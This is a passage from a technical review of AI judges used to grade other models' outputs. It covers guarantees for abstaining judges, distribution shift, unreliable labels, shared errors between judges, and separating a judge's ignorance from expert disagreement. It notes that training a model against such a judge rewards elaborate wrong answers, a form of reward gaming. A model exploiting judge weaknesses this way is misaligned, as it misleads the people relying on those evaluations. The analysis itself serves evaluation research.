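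The evidence did raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge on PopQA, from 44% to 88% before any abstention. In one example, a judge accepted "Chad" as the North African country with a plain green flag, then reversed its verdict after search results pointed to Libya. But the system searches only when the judge is uncertain, so it never checks errors that the judge makes confidently.

### Choosing among many pairs of thresholds

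With 1,000 calibration items, each threshold can take up to 1,000 values, so the method may choose from a million pairs. The 95% confidence applies to a pair fixed in advance, but the search favours pairs that did well partly by luck. If a developer tested 20 unacceptable pairs on independent data, and each had a 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure, but a search over all pairs has no stopping rule like this.

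A Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of pairs, so the bounds hold for all of them at once. For a million pairs, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.00000005, and certifying an error rate of 5% takes 328 accepted items without an error instead of 59. With Qwen3-8B in both roles and a limit of 20%, the correction reduced acceptance from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open, from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, and from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA. At a limit of 10%, the corrected method accepted at most 1% of answers on every dataset.

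The main results use the uncorrected search, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover them. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is far too strict, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same items, and that error rates stayed under the limit without it. Both points are reasonable, but the paper reports averages over the 100 splits, which don't show how often a single split exceeded the limit. This matters because a developer has only one split. A simpler solution is to choose the pair on one part of the labels and test only that pair on the rest, which needs no correction but leaves fewer labels for each step.

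The judge can also accept more items when it has more calibration labels. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 20% and no correction, acceptance was 55% with 200 calibration items, 74% with 1,000 and 77% with 1,500. A better uncertainty score can raise acceptance more than extra labels do. Fine-tuning the judge to predict its own errors raised acceptance on HotpotQA from 4% to 44% at a limit of 10%.

### Averages hide the worst inputs

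A certificate covers the average error rate over accepted inputs from the same distribution as the calibration set, but guarantees nothing about any particular input. Suppose the calibration set contains 1,000 accepted verdicts, of which 900 concern general knowledge and 100 concern drugs. If 2% of the first group and 32% of the second are wrong, the 50 errors in total are few enough to certify a limit of 7%. Yet someone who asks only about drugs gets a wrong verdict about a third of the time.

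The developer can calibrate each group separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a similar division for measuring a model's accuracy, because a judge's performance can vary across the evaluation set. Separate calibration requires knowing the groups in advance and having enough labels in each. To limit the error rate to 5% in each of ten groups, with 95% confidence that all ten limits hold, the developer needs 104 accepted items without an error in each group. The guarantee still covers only the average error rate within each group, so a weakness confined to one class of drugs could remain hidden.

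### When the inputs change

If a hospital adopts the same judge and half of the accepted questions now concern drugs, the error rate rises to 17%, although the judge is no worse on either kind of question. The certified figure remains 7%. Optimising a model against the judge can cause a larger shift in the inputs.

Moderate shifts did little harm in two tests. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others. It met its 85% target in 91.0% of splits, although acceptance fell to 55.4%. However, they divided the chatbots at random, so the new ones were not systematically more capable than the old ones. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months. Fewer than half of the top results were the same, but error rates stayed under the limits. The questions and answers had not changed, so this tested only changes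 in the evidence.

Weighted calibration is one way to correct for a known shift. It gives each calibration item the weight *p*_new(*x*)/*p*_old(*x*), which is how common such inputs are now relative to before. In the hospital example, drug questions get a weight of 5 and general questions a weight of 0.56. The developer can apply the weights by keeping all 100 drug questions and a random 100 of the 900 general ones. Applying the usual bound to the remaining 200 verdicts, the developer would find that the threshold is too lenient.

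This correction leaves 800 of the 1,000 labelled verdicts unused. The developer also needs a good estimate of the weights, though unlabelled examples of the new inputs can be enough for that. Above all, every kind of new input must already occur in the calibration set, and the judge must be as reliable on each kind as before. If the hospital starts asking about a drug approved after calibration, reweighting cannot help, because the calibration set contains no questions about that drug.

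The alternative is to recalibrate by labelling a fresh sample of the new inputs. This doesn't require an estimate of the shift, but it needs at least another 59 accepted labels for a limit of 5%, and usually many more. Badshah and colleagues say that any change to the task, the judge or the model under evaluation requires recalibration. Read strictly, this would require new labels throughout training, because a model in training changes with every update. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) raises a related concern about comparing models, which is that a correction estimated for one model's answers may not fit another's.

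### When the labels are wrong

Neither remedy helps if the calibration labels are unreliable. Suppose the labeller and the judge share a misconception that makes both give the same wrong answer on 10% of the accepted items, and they agree on the rest. The calibration set then shows no errors, so 59 items are enough to certify an error rate of at most 5%, although the true rate is 10%. More labels from the same source would only strengthen the false guarantee.

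The main labels in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* come from a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, that compared each answer with reference answers. On NQ-Open, with Qwen3-14B as the judge and a limit of 15%, the system accepted 56% of answers under these labels, but none when an answer had to match a reference answer exactly to be labelled correct. Exact matching marks correct answers as wrong if they are worded differently, so the model's labels may well be better. But three of the four judges come from the same family of models as the labeller, and they may share some of its errors.

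*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar weakness in its own tests of AI judges on code quality. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 items, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Jung and colleagues do use human preferences, but this means they guarantee only agreement with people. If a confident style sways people, a judge with the same bias can still meet the guarantee.

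### How many labels a weaker judge can save

Trustworthy labels are scarce, so a developer might use AI verdicts to replace some of them when measuring a model's overall accuracy. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the judge performs worse at the task than the model it evaluates, this can save at most half of the labels, no matter how many verdicts the judge gives.

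The saving depends on a method that corrects the judge's bias. The judge scores many answers, and people provide true scores for *n* of them. The average difference between the true scores and the judge's scores on those *n* answers is an estimate of the bias, which the developer adds to the judge's average score on the rest. The developer can also give the judge less influence when its scores are only weakly related to the true ones. With unlimited verdicts and the best choice of influence, the estimate is as precise as one from

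$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

true labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. If ρ² is at most one half, the judge can at most double the value of each label.

A weaker judge has a low correlation because its own mistakes lead it to misgrade the model. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy. The judge, also 90% accurate, answers each question itself and marks the model wrong whenever they disagree. In the most favourable case, the two never err on the same question. The judge then catches the model's errors on 10% of questions but also objects on the 10% where the judge itself is mistaken, so half of its objections are false alarms. Here ρ² is 0.44, so 1,000 labels with the judge's help are worth 1,800 without it. If the two share some errors, the judge helps less, because it approves the model's answer wherever both are wrong.

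A judge's uncorrected verdicts can rank better models below worse ones. Dorner and colleagues consider yes-or-no tasks on which several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong. The judge marks those additional correct answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score and the whole ranking is reversed. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Llama-3 70B had an accuracy of 79%, but using its answers as labels strongly distorted the ranking of the top ten models.

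The correction needs many more calibration labels when the judge is barely better than chance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses a judge that recognises right and wrong answers with the same probability *q*. The number of labels needed to ensure that the correction improves on the raw verdicts grows roughly as 2*q*/(2*q* − 1)². By this formula, a judge with *q* = 0.55 needs about 39 times as many labels as one with *q* = 0.9.

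The limit of one half does not apply when a strong judge evaluates a weaker model. Dorner and colleagues ran experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and found savings of more than half only when leading models judged substantially weaker ones. They also proved a slightly weaker version of the limit for judges that give graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, so adding a confidence score to each verdict does not remove the need for labels.

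## Confidence across seventeen AI judges, from checkable answers to free prose

How often a judge has to abstain depends on how well its confidence identifies its errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured this for seventeen AI judges, on tasks ranging from checking an answer against a document to judging free prose with nothing to compare it to.

Most of the study concerns JEV, a cheap commercial judge from TypeSafe. JEV reads the instructions, the material and a list of permitted verdicts, then returns a probability for each verdict without writing any text. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. Li and colleagues asked fourteen language models to state their verdicts and probabilities in the same format, and added two reward models. They mainly compare JEV with GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive judge in the study. Based on a sample of 120 judgments,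 JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18.

Three public benchmarks provided most of the items. RewardBench contributed 1,500 pairs of chatbot responses. JudgeBench contributed 350 pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to a hard question in mathematics, coding, reasoning or general knowledge. HaluEval contributed 3,000 items in which the judge decides whether supplied evidence supports an answer.

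Benchmark labels can be wrong, so the team also reviewed 183 items by hand, including every item that JEV or GPT-6 had apparently got wrong in a subset of 990. The reviewer saw neither the labels nor the judges' verdicts. A language model then judged the same items, and an author settled the 39 on which it disagreed with the reviewer. The check was small and done by people who knew the study's purpose, but it changes the interpretation of several results.

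### Where confidence works

JEV's confidence was at least 90% on 3,744 of the 4,850 items. On those, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. On the other 1,106, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%. If JEV keeps its confident verdicts and GPT-6 decides the rest, overall accuracy is

$$\frac{3{,}744 \times 94.7\% + 1{,}106 \times 75.0\%}{4{,}850} \approx 90.2\%$$

JEV's accuracy without escalation is about 88.5%, calculated by replacing 75.0% with 67.7%. GPT-6 scored 90.0% when it judged everything, at three times the cost of the combination. Escalating randomly chosen items at the same cost as the combination would have given 89.0%.

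JEV's confident verdicts included about 200 errors. Keeping these verdicts instead of using GPT-6's did not lower accuracy, because GPT-6 was wrong about as often on the same items. When the confidence score is used to decide which items go to the stronger judge, it only has to identify those on which that judge is better.

The judges differed greatly in how useful their confidence was. The table shows six of them, each judging every pair once. The last column gives the share of a judge's JudgeBench errors that it made with at least 90% confidence.

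| Judge | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench AUROC | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench AUROC | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 92.5% | 0.875 | 78.6% | 0.745 | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 0.894 | 93.1% | 0.907 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 0.883 | 87.4% | 0.631 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 0.856 | 88.9% | 0.774 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.1% | 0.692 | 77.4% | 0.626 | 67% |
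| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 0.628 | 64.0% | 0.538 | 3% |

An accurate judge can still be confident when it is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate judge on RewardBench, but it made two-thirds of its JudgeBench errors with high confidence. Qwen3.5 was almost as accurate as JEV on JudgeBench, but its confidence was much less useful. GPT-4.1 mini made few confident errors only because it was rarely confident. Its confidence reached 90% on 28 of the 350 pairs, and it was wrong on four of those.

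Some of this false confidence depends on the order of the responses. Swapping them changed Qwen3.5's verdict on 187 pairs, and its original confidence had been at least 90% on 131 of these. JEV changed its verdict on 95 pairs, only three of them at that confidence. Averaging the probabilities from both orders raised AUROC on all 1,850 preference pairs from 0.692 to 0.833 for Qwen3.5 and from 0.817 to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but hardly changed it for JEV.

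### Reading a verdict and deriving one

JEV did about as well as GPT-6 on ordinary chat quality, refusals of harmful requests, and checking an answer against supplied evidence, where the verdict was evident from the text. It fell behind when it had to work something out, by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles.

JEV's accuracy relative to GPT-6 can vary even within a single subject, such as coding. JEV was right on all of RewardBench's code-repair pairs, where the bug is visible in the text, and GPT-6 was right on 99.3% of them. But JEV trailed GPT-6 by 21 points on JudgeBench's programming problems, where the judge has to trace what the code does. This is probably because JEV returns its probabilities without first writing out any reasoning, while a model like GPT-6 can reason before it answers.

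JEV's confidence partly reflects this boundary. About 65% of JudgeBench pairs fell below 90% confidence, compared with 25% of RewardBench pairs. But the remaining, confident verdicts were also wrong more often on JudgeBench, at 5.7% compared with 1.8% on RewardBench. In one JudgeBench problem, the task is to find how far a parachutist falls from rest before she reaches 95% of her terminal speed. The formula gives 345 metres. One response gave 345 after a flawed derivation, and the other gave 270. JEV assigned the wrong answer, 270, a probability of 91%, so a 90% threshold would have accepted it.

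The hand review confirms that the gap on JudgeBench is real. Of the 69 JudgeBench pairs on which JEV and GPT-6 disagreed, the reviewers agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, and reached no clear decision on the other 11.

### Why one correction does not fit every task

A judge that reports 90% confidence is right at different rates on different tasks, so a developer might try to correct its confidence with temperature scaling. Li and colleagues fitted the scaling constant separately for each benchmark, using 32 to 64 examples. With two possible verdicts, a confidence of 90% becomes 97% under the RewardBench constant of 0.65, 74% under the JudgeBench constant of 2.15, and 62% under the HaluEval constant of 4.45. A correction fitted on HaluEval would therefore make JEV far too cautious on RewardBench.

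The corrections didn't reliably help even on new items from the same benchmark. Li and colleagues measured the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability JEV gave the right label. It fell from 0.496 to 0.304 on HaluEval, but rose from 0.449 to 0.475 on JudgeBench and from 0.192 to 0.216 on RewardBench. JEV was already well calibrated on JudgeBench and RewardBench, so there was little to gain, and so few examples give a noisy estimate of the constant. The large correction on HaluEval may partly be due to wrong labels, which make confident correct verdicts look like confident errors.

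Thresholds have the same problem. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, JEV needed to escalate 0% of items on RewardBench, 11% on HaluEval and 90% on JudgeBench.

Li and colleagues chose a threshold using 96 labelled pairs and fixed it before looking at any test results. They chose 90%, the most permissive threshold that lost no more than two points of accuracy relative to GPT-6. On 1,610 other pairs, the combination of JEV and GPT-6 escalated 31.5% and was right on 93.4%, while GPT-6 alone was right on 92.5%. The combination cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone. It could beat GPT-6 because JEV was confidently right on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong.

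With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the same rule chose a threshold of 70%, and the combination lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench, so the easier RewardBench pairs dominated the choice. A stricter rule requires even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points:

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02$$

For each of *n* labelled items, *d* is 1 if only the combination is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. These values have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation *s*. Suppose *d* is −1 for two items out of 100 and 0 for the rest. The average loss is exactly two points, but the pessimistic estimate is 4.3, so the rule rejects that threshold and tries a higher one. The rule limits only the loss relative to GPT-6, whereas the guarantees for abstaining judges limit the error rate itself.

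### A live test on new tasks

Li and colleagues then tested the stricter rule on two new sets of items on which JEV was weak. One contained right and wrong answers to questions in science, mathematics, programming and instruction following. The other was a part of JudgeBench that the study had not used, although about a third of its pairs repeated earlier questions with different answers. They fixed the procedure in advance, used 100 labelled pairs from each set to choose its threshold, and ran the system on the remaining 570.

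JEV alone was right on 76.1% of these pairs, and GPT-6 alone on 90.2%. To match GPT-6, the combined system had to escalate 74% of the pairs, which cut the cost by only a quarter and left the median response time almost unchanged. The system worked worst on questions about following formatting instructions, where JEV's AUROC was 0.57 and the system escalated 86% of pairs.

The result is good evidence that a carefully chosen threshold can protect accuracy when the first judge is weak. But the procedure requires trustworthy labels and a much better judge to escalate to. Most of the answers came from older and smaller models, such as Llama 3 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-6 could judge these answers well. A developer supervising GPT-6 itself may not have a much better judge available.

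### Elaborate wrong answers

A judge can also be confident because a wrong answer looks good. RM-Bench tests this with a right and a wrong answer to each prompt, each written in three styles, from concise to detailed with headings and lists. Li and colleagues used 500 of its prompts. In the table, Skywork is a modern reward model, and the last two rows describe JEV's confidence when given each pair in both orders.

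| | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV, accuracy | 89.4% | 85.4% | 76.6% |
| GPT-6, accuracy | 90.3% | 91.8% | 90.1% |
| Skywork, accuracy | 91.9% | 87.3% | 70.6% |
| JEV, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| JEV, error rate at 90% confidence or more | 1.5% | 3.0% | 7.9% |

The style lowers JEV's accuracy and makes its confidence less useful for detecting errors. Someone who tested the 90% threshold on pairs in matching styles would expect 3% of the accepted verdicts to be wrong. If the wrong answers were then written more elaborately, with no change in content, that rate would more than double.

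A general preference for length doesn't explain this. When JudgeBench answers differed clearly in length, JEV picked the longer one 46% of the time, and the longer one was right 50% of the time.

Escalating to GPT-6 still recovered most of the lost accuracy, because style barely affected GPT-6. With a 90% threshold, the combination was right on 89.1% of the pairs with an elaborate wrong answer, one point below GPT-6 alone. A 99% threshold matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 76% of the pairs.

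Training a model against such a judge would reward the model for elaboration, and penalizing low-confidence verdicts would remove only part of that reward.

### Prose without a reference

Confidence failed completely on longer free-text responses that the judge had to check from memory. Li and colleagues tested JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4, but not GPT-6, on 200 responses to general questions from HaluEval. Human annotators had marked half of the responses as containing false information. Each judge saw only the question and the response.

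| | JEV | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the labels | 53.5% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Mean confidence | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| AUROC | 0.498 | 0.482 | 0.510 |

Guessing would agree with half of the labels. With an AUROC near 0.5, no confidence threshold could have selected a reliable subset. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. JEV scored 0.82, worse than the 0.5 that a judge would have scored by always answering "50%".

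Some of this could come from the labels, which Li and colleagues took from HaluEval without checking. In their review of HaluEval's short answers, they replaced 28 of 240 labels. But label errors would have to be extremely common to explain the whole result. If a judge were right 90% of the time and its errors were independent of the label errors, 45% of the labels would have to be wrong to lower measured agreement to 54%. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for JEV's agreement is wide, from 46.5% to 60.5%.

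The same three judges did better on 400 summaries that came with the source document, agreeing with 69% to 70% of the labels. JEV's AUROC there was 0.689 and GPT-5.4's was 0.722, but GPT-4.1 mini's was only 0.453. The source document may explain the improvement, but the two samples also differ in other ways. The false summaries were deliberate fabrications, while people had annotated the general responses for whatever errors they contained. Testing the document's effect fairly would require giving judges the same responses with and without a reference.

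These free-prose responses are worrying for oversight because a developer without labels would have had no reason to escalate. Three judges had average confidence above 90%. On JudgeBench, JEV's lower confidence at least indicated that the task was hard.

### Errors that a stronger judge repeats

Escalating an item to a stronger judge can correct an error only if the stronger judge doesn't make the same error. JEV gave 2,332 items a confidence of 100% and was right on 97.8% of them, leaving about 50 errors. JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of these items, so sending them all to GPT-6 would have corrected at most two errors.

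Li and colleagues also sorted items by how many of the other 13 language-model judges got them wrong. JEV and GPT-6 were both almost always right on items that none of the others got wrong. JEV trailed GPT-6 by 13 to 15 points on items that three to nine of the others got wrong, so these are the items worth escalating. On the 311 items that at least ten of the others got wrong, JEV and GPT-6 both scored 9.6%. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so either the judges tended toward the same wrong verdict or the labels were wrong.

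The hand review suggests that both happened. It included 55 items on which JEV and GPT-6 both disagreed with the label. The reviewers agreed with the judges on 30 of these (24 from HaluEval) and with the label on nine, and reached no clear decision on the other 16. Raw benchmark figures can therefore greatly exaggerate how often judges share an error.

However, GPT-6 and JEV do share some real errors. GPT-6 was wrong on 24 JudgeBench pairs according to the labels, but the reviewers confirmed only five of these errors. JEV had made four of the same five. The numbers are tiny, but they fit a simple explanation, which is that questions hard enough for the stronger judge to get wrong are usually too hard for the weaker one as well.

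Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a stronger overlap in tasks that require a score. They had JEV and three inexpensive language models rate essays, chatbot replies and dialogues on criteria such as grammar or helpfulness. From each of seven sets of ratings, they took JEV's 12 most confident errors and checked the language models' ratings of the same 84 items. Of these 252 ratings, 242 (96%) repeated JEV's error. The expected figure was 50%, based on how often each model gave that wrong score to other items with the same criterion and human score. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated JEV's error 95% of the time.

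Because the judges shared so many errors, escalation saved money but added little accuracy. Even with thresholds chosen on the test items, escalating from JEV to an inexpensive model never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. On JudgeBench, by contrast, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 apparent errors because it could work out answers that JEV couldn't. In the rating tasks, the language models were rarely much better than JEV. On one set, always giving the same score would have matched the human ratings 60% of the time, more often than JEV or any of the three language models did.

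Rao and Callison-Burch can't say why the judges err alike. The models may share training data, the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions, or the errors may fall on items that humans disagree about. On the sets with several raters, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about.

### What agreement between judges can show

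For a developer without true labels, agreement between two judges is weaker evidence that they are right when the judges make the same errors, even though shared errors make them agree more often. Suppose two judges each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%, and 98.8% of the verdicts they agree on are right. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every question, but only 90% of those verdicts are right.

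Disagreement between two judges is more informative than agreement. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on 69 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, which implies an average error rate of at least 9.9%. Measured against the labels, it was 14.1%. Agreement puts no upper limit on the error rate, because both judges could be wrong on every question where they agree.

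Scores for customer-service calls may be an example. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 rate AI voice agents. For calls to a telecoms company, the two models gave similar scores on two safety measures, but the human scores were three to six times as high. Comparing only the models would not have revealed this difference. The paper reports averages, not individual verdicts, so we can't tell whether the two models misjudged the same calls.

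The problem may grow as models improve. Rao and Callison-Burch cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who compared more than 350 language models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. They also cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A newer judge may then be more accurate than an older one but a worse check on a new model, because it is more likely to share that model's mistakes.

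Adding judges doesn't solve this if they tend to make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median score from JEV and the three language models, then repeated this with a second fast judge, Perplexity's Decider, in place of JEV. Neither panel was ever significantly more accurate than its best member.

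## Telling a judge's ignorance from disagreement among experts

Researchers usually test a reliability signal by checking whether it ranks wrong verdicts below right ones. On open-ended tasks, such as rating an essay or a reply to someone in distress, competent experts may split 60 to 40 over the right verdict. There is then no single right verdict to compare with the judge's, and the test result depends on how the researchers produced the label.

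Suppose experts split 60 to 40 on every item in a test set, and a judge always gives the majority's verdict. If each label comes from one randomly chosen expert, the judge appears to be wrong on 40% of items. No signal could predict those errors better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5), because they depend only on which expert the researchers asked. If the labels are majority verdicts, the same judge makes no errors.

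### Predicting the split

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that majority labels also distort measures of calibration. The usual measure groups verdicts by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that match the majority. A classifier that always predicted the exact split of human opinion would be 100% accurate, because its most likely label would always be the majority's. But where people split 60 to 40, it would report 60% confidence, and the measure would count it as underconfident by 40 points. To score well, it would have to report near certainty even on items that divide people.

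Baan and colleagues confirmed this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It uses sentence pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. A classifier that reported the recorded split in judgments had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary trained language model.

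They propose measuring the distance between the predicted shares *f* and the human shares π on each item:

$$\text{distance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |f_c - \pi_c|$$

If a model predicts 90 to 10 where people split 60 to 40, its distance from human opinion is 0.3. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from human opinion fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling made badly wrong predictions less common, but it also made some nearly exact ones worse.

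This measure needs many labels for each item. A recorded share of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 labels and 22 points with five. The recorded split may also reflect more than real disagreement. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate differences in how raters interpret an item from inattention and from the effect of forcing a choice. If all raters think "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels for a comment but must pick one, the data may show an even split among people who agree. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The judge that looked best under the usual validation performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several correct ratings.

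### Two reasons for a 60% probability

A judge may predict a 60 to 40 split because experts disagree, or because it cannot predict the answer they agree on. Suppose it predicts 60% "yes" for each of 100 items, one expert labels each item, and 60 of the labels are "yes". The judge is calibrated, but the experts may be split 60 to 40 on every item, or they may be unanimous on every item, with the judge unable to tell the 60 "yes" items from the 40 "no" items. A label from a second expert for each item would distinguish the two cases. The two labels would match on about 52% of the items if the experts are split, and on all of them if the experts are unanimous. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) offers a method with guarantees for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but it too requires several independent labels per item.

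Common uncertainty scores mix disagreement among experts (aleatoric uncertainty) with the judge's ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that such scores work well for language models on unambiguous questions but are close to random on ambiguous ones. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of asking what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers, so a model that is uncertain which of them to give is still unlikely to be wrong.

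Staliūnaitė and colleagues improved error detection by adding information about which questions were ambiguous, but those questions are hard to identify. In their tests with Llama 3.1 8B on a dataset of ambiguous questions, uncertainty scores identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of about 0.54. A classifier using the model's internal representations reached 0.73.

### A belief about the expert pool

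In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) tries to separate a judge's ignorance from disagreement among experts, using only the judge's outputs and the expert labels already collected. Lail, who works for the evaluation company Composo AI, wants experts to label the cases where their labels would be most informative.

The unknown quantity is *p*, the shares of the expert pool that would give each label to an item. The judge predicts these shares as *q̂*, and the model treats that prediction as if it were λ labels already in hand. The number λ is the trust placed in the judge on that item. The belief about *p* is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over shares that add up to one. If *c* counts the labels that experts have actually given, then

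$$p \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\lambda \hat q), \qquad p \mid c \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\lambda \hat q + c)$$

If the judge predicts 60% "yes" and λ is 5, the prediction counts as three "yes" labels and two "no" labels. When one expert says "yes", the totals become four and two, and the estimated share of "yes" labels rises to 67%.

A regression sets λ for each item, using features such as the judge's stated confidence, the variation in its predictions between versions of the prompt, and the item's distance from labelled items. Its weights are the ones that make the collected labels most probable. Distance therefore lowers trust only if the judge has predicted worse on distant items, so the method doesn't have to assume that unfamiliar inputs are hard.

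Uncertainty about the next expert's label *y* then divides exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(m)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)\mid c]}_{\text{expected disagreement}} + \underbrace{I(y;p\mid c)}_{\text{information in one more label}}$$

Here *m* is the estimated split and *H* is entropy, which is highest for an even split. The information one more label would give about *p* measures the judge's remaining ignorance. Total uncertainty depends only on the estimated split, not on how much evidence supports it. The table applies the formula to three items with two possible labels. Evidence is the trust λ plus the number of expert labels, and the last three columns are in bits.

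| Item | Estimated split | Evidence | Total uncertainty | Expected disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 to 40 | 5 | 0.971 | 0.842 | 0.129 |
| B | 60 to 40 | 100 | 0.971 | 0.964 | 0.007 |
| C | 80 to 20 | 5 | 0.722 | 0.601 | 0.121 |

A and B have the same total uncertainty, but one more label would give 18 times as much information about A as about B. It would move the estimate for A from 60% to either 67% or 50%, and the estimate for B by less than one point. Ranking by entropy would also send B to an expert before C, although a label for C is about 17 times as informative as one for B.

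### Dice with known biases

Lail tested the method on 500 invented three-sided dice so that the split for each item would be known. Each roll stands for one expert's label, so a die's bias is the split in its pool of experts. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Some descriptions gave no information about the bias, while others revealed it almost completely. The model then received up to ten actual rolls as labels.

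Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and only 0.08 with the true disagreement. Estimated disagreement had a correlation of 0.45 with the true disagreement and −0.12 with the error. As the number of rolls increased, average ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

The judge's stated confidence bore little relation to its accuracy. The error in the table is the sum of the differences between predicted and true shares, and it can range from 0 to 2. Lail gives two figures for the third row.

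| Information in the description | Judge's error | Stated confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The judge may have been confident about the dice that had no description because it treated them as fair. Whatever the cause, a developer who sent low-confidence items to experts would have bought labels for dice that the judge already predicted almost perfectly.

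The result shows that the regression can separate the two components when it has a good feature. But Lail gave it the amount of information in each description, which is nearly a direct measure of how much the judge knew, and a developer has no such feature for real inputs. Plain entropy tracked error nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.57. This judge predicted an even split when it knew nothing, so high entropy on the dice often did mean ignorance.

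### Choosing what to label in ChaosNLI

ChaosNLI is a harder test because people disagree about its items. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how the annotators had split on 3,113 sentence pairs. Its average error was 0.458, about three times what sampling noise would produce, and its average stated confidence was 90.3 out of 100.

Lail revealed between zero and ten labels for each pair, then applied several rules, each of which selected the 10% of pairs that should get more. Lail kept half of the annotations hidden to measure how much closer the new labels brought the estimates to the real split. The table gives the total error removed across the 311 chosen pairs.

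| Pairs chosen for labelling | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than chance. But a rule that did not use the judge, and simply gave more labels to the pairs with the fewest, did almost as well. The difference was 0.7, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to +7.1, so it could easily be noise.

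The two rules performed alike because the fitted trust was nearly the same for every pair, at about five labels. Estimated ignorance therefore depended mostly on how many labels a pair already had, which anyone can count without a model. The experiment is good evidence that existing labels should affect where new ones go, but it doesn't show that the method can find items a judge misunderstands. If new inputs all arrive without labels and trust again varies little between them, ranking by ignorance gives almost the same order as ranking by entropy.

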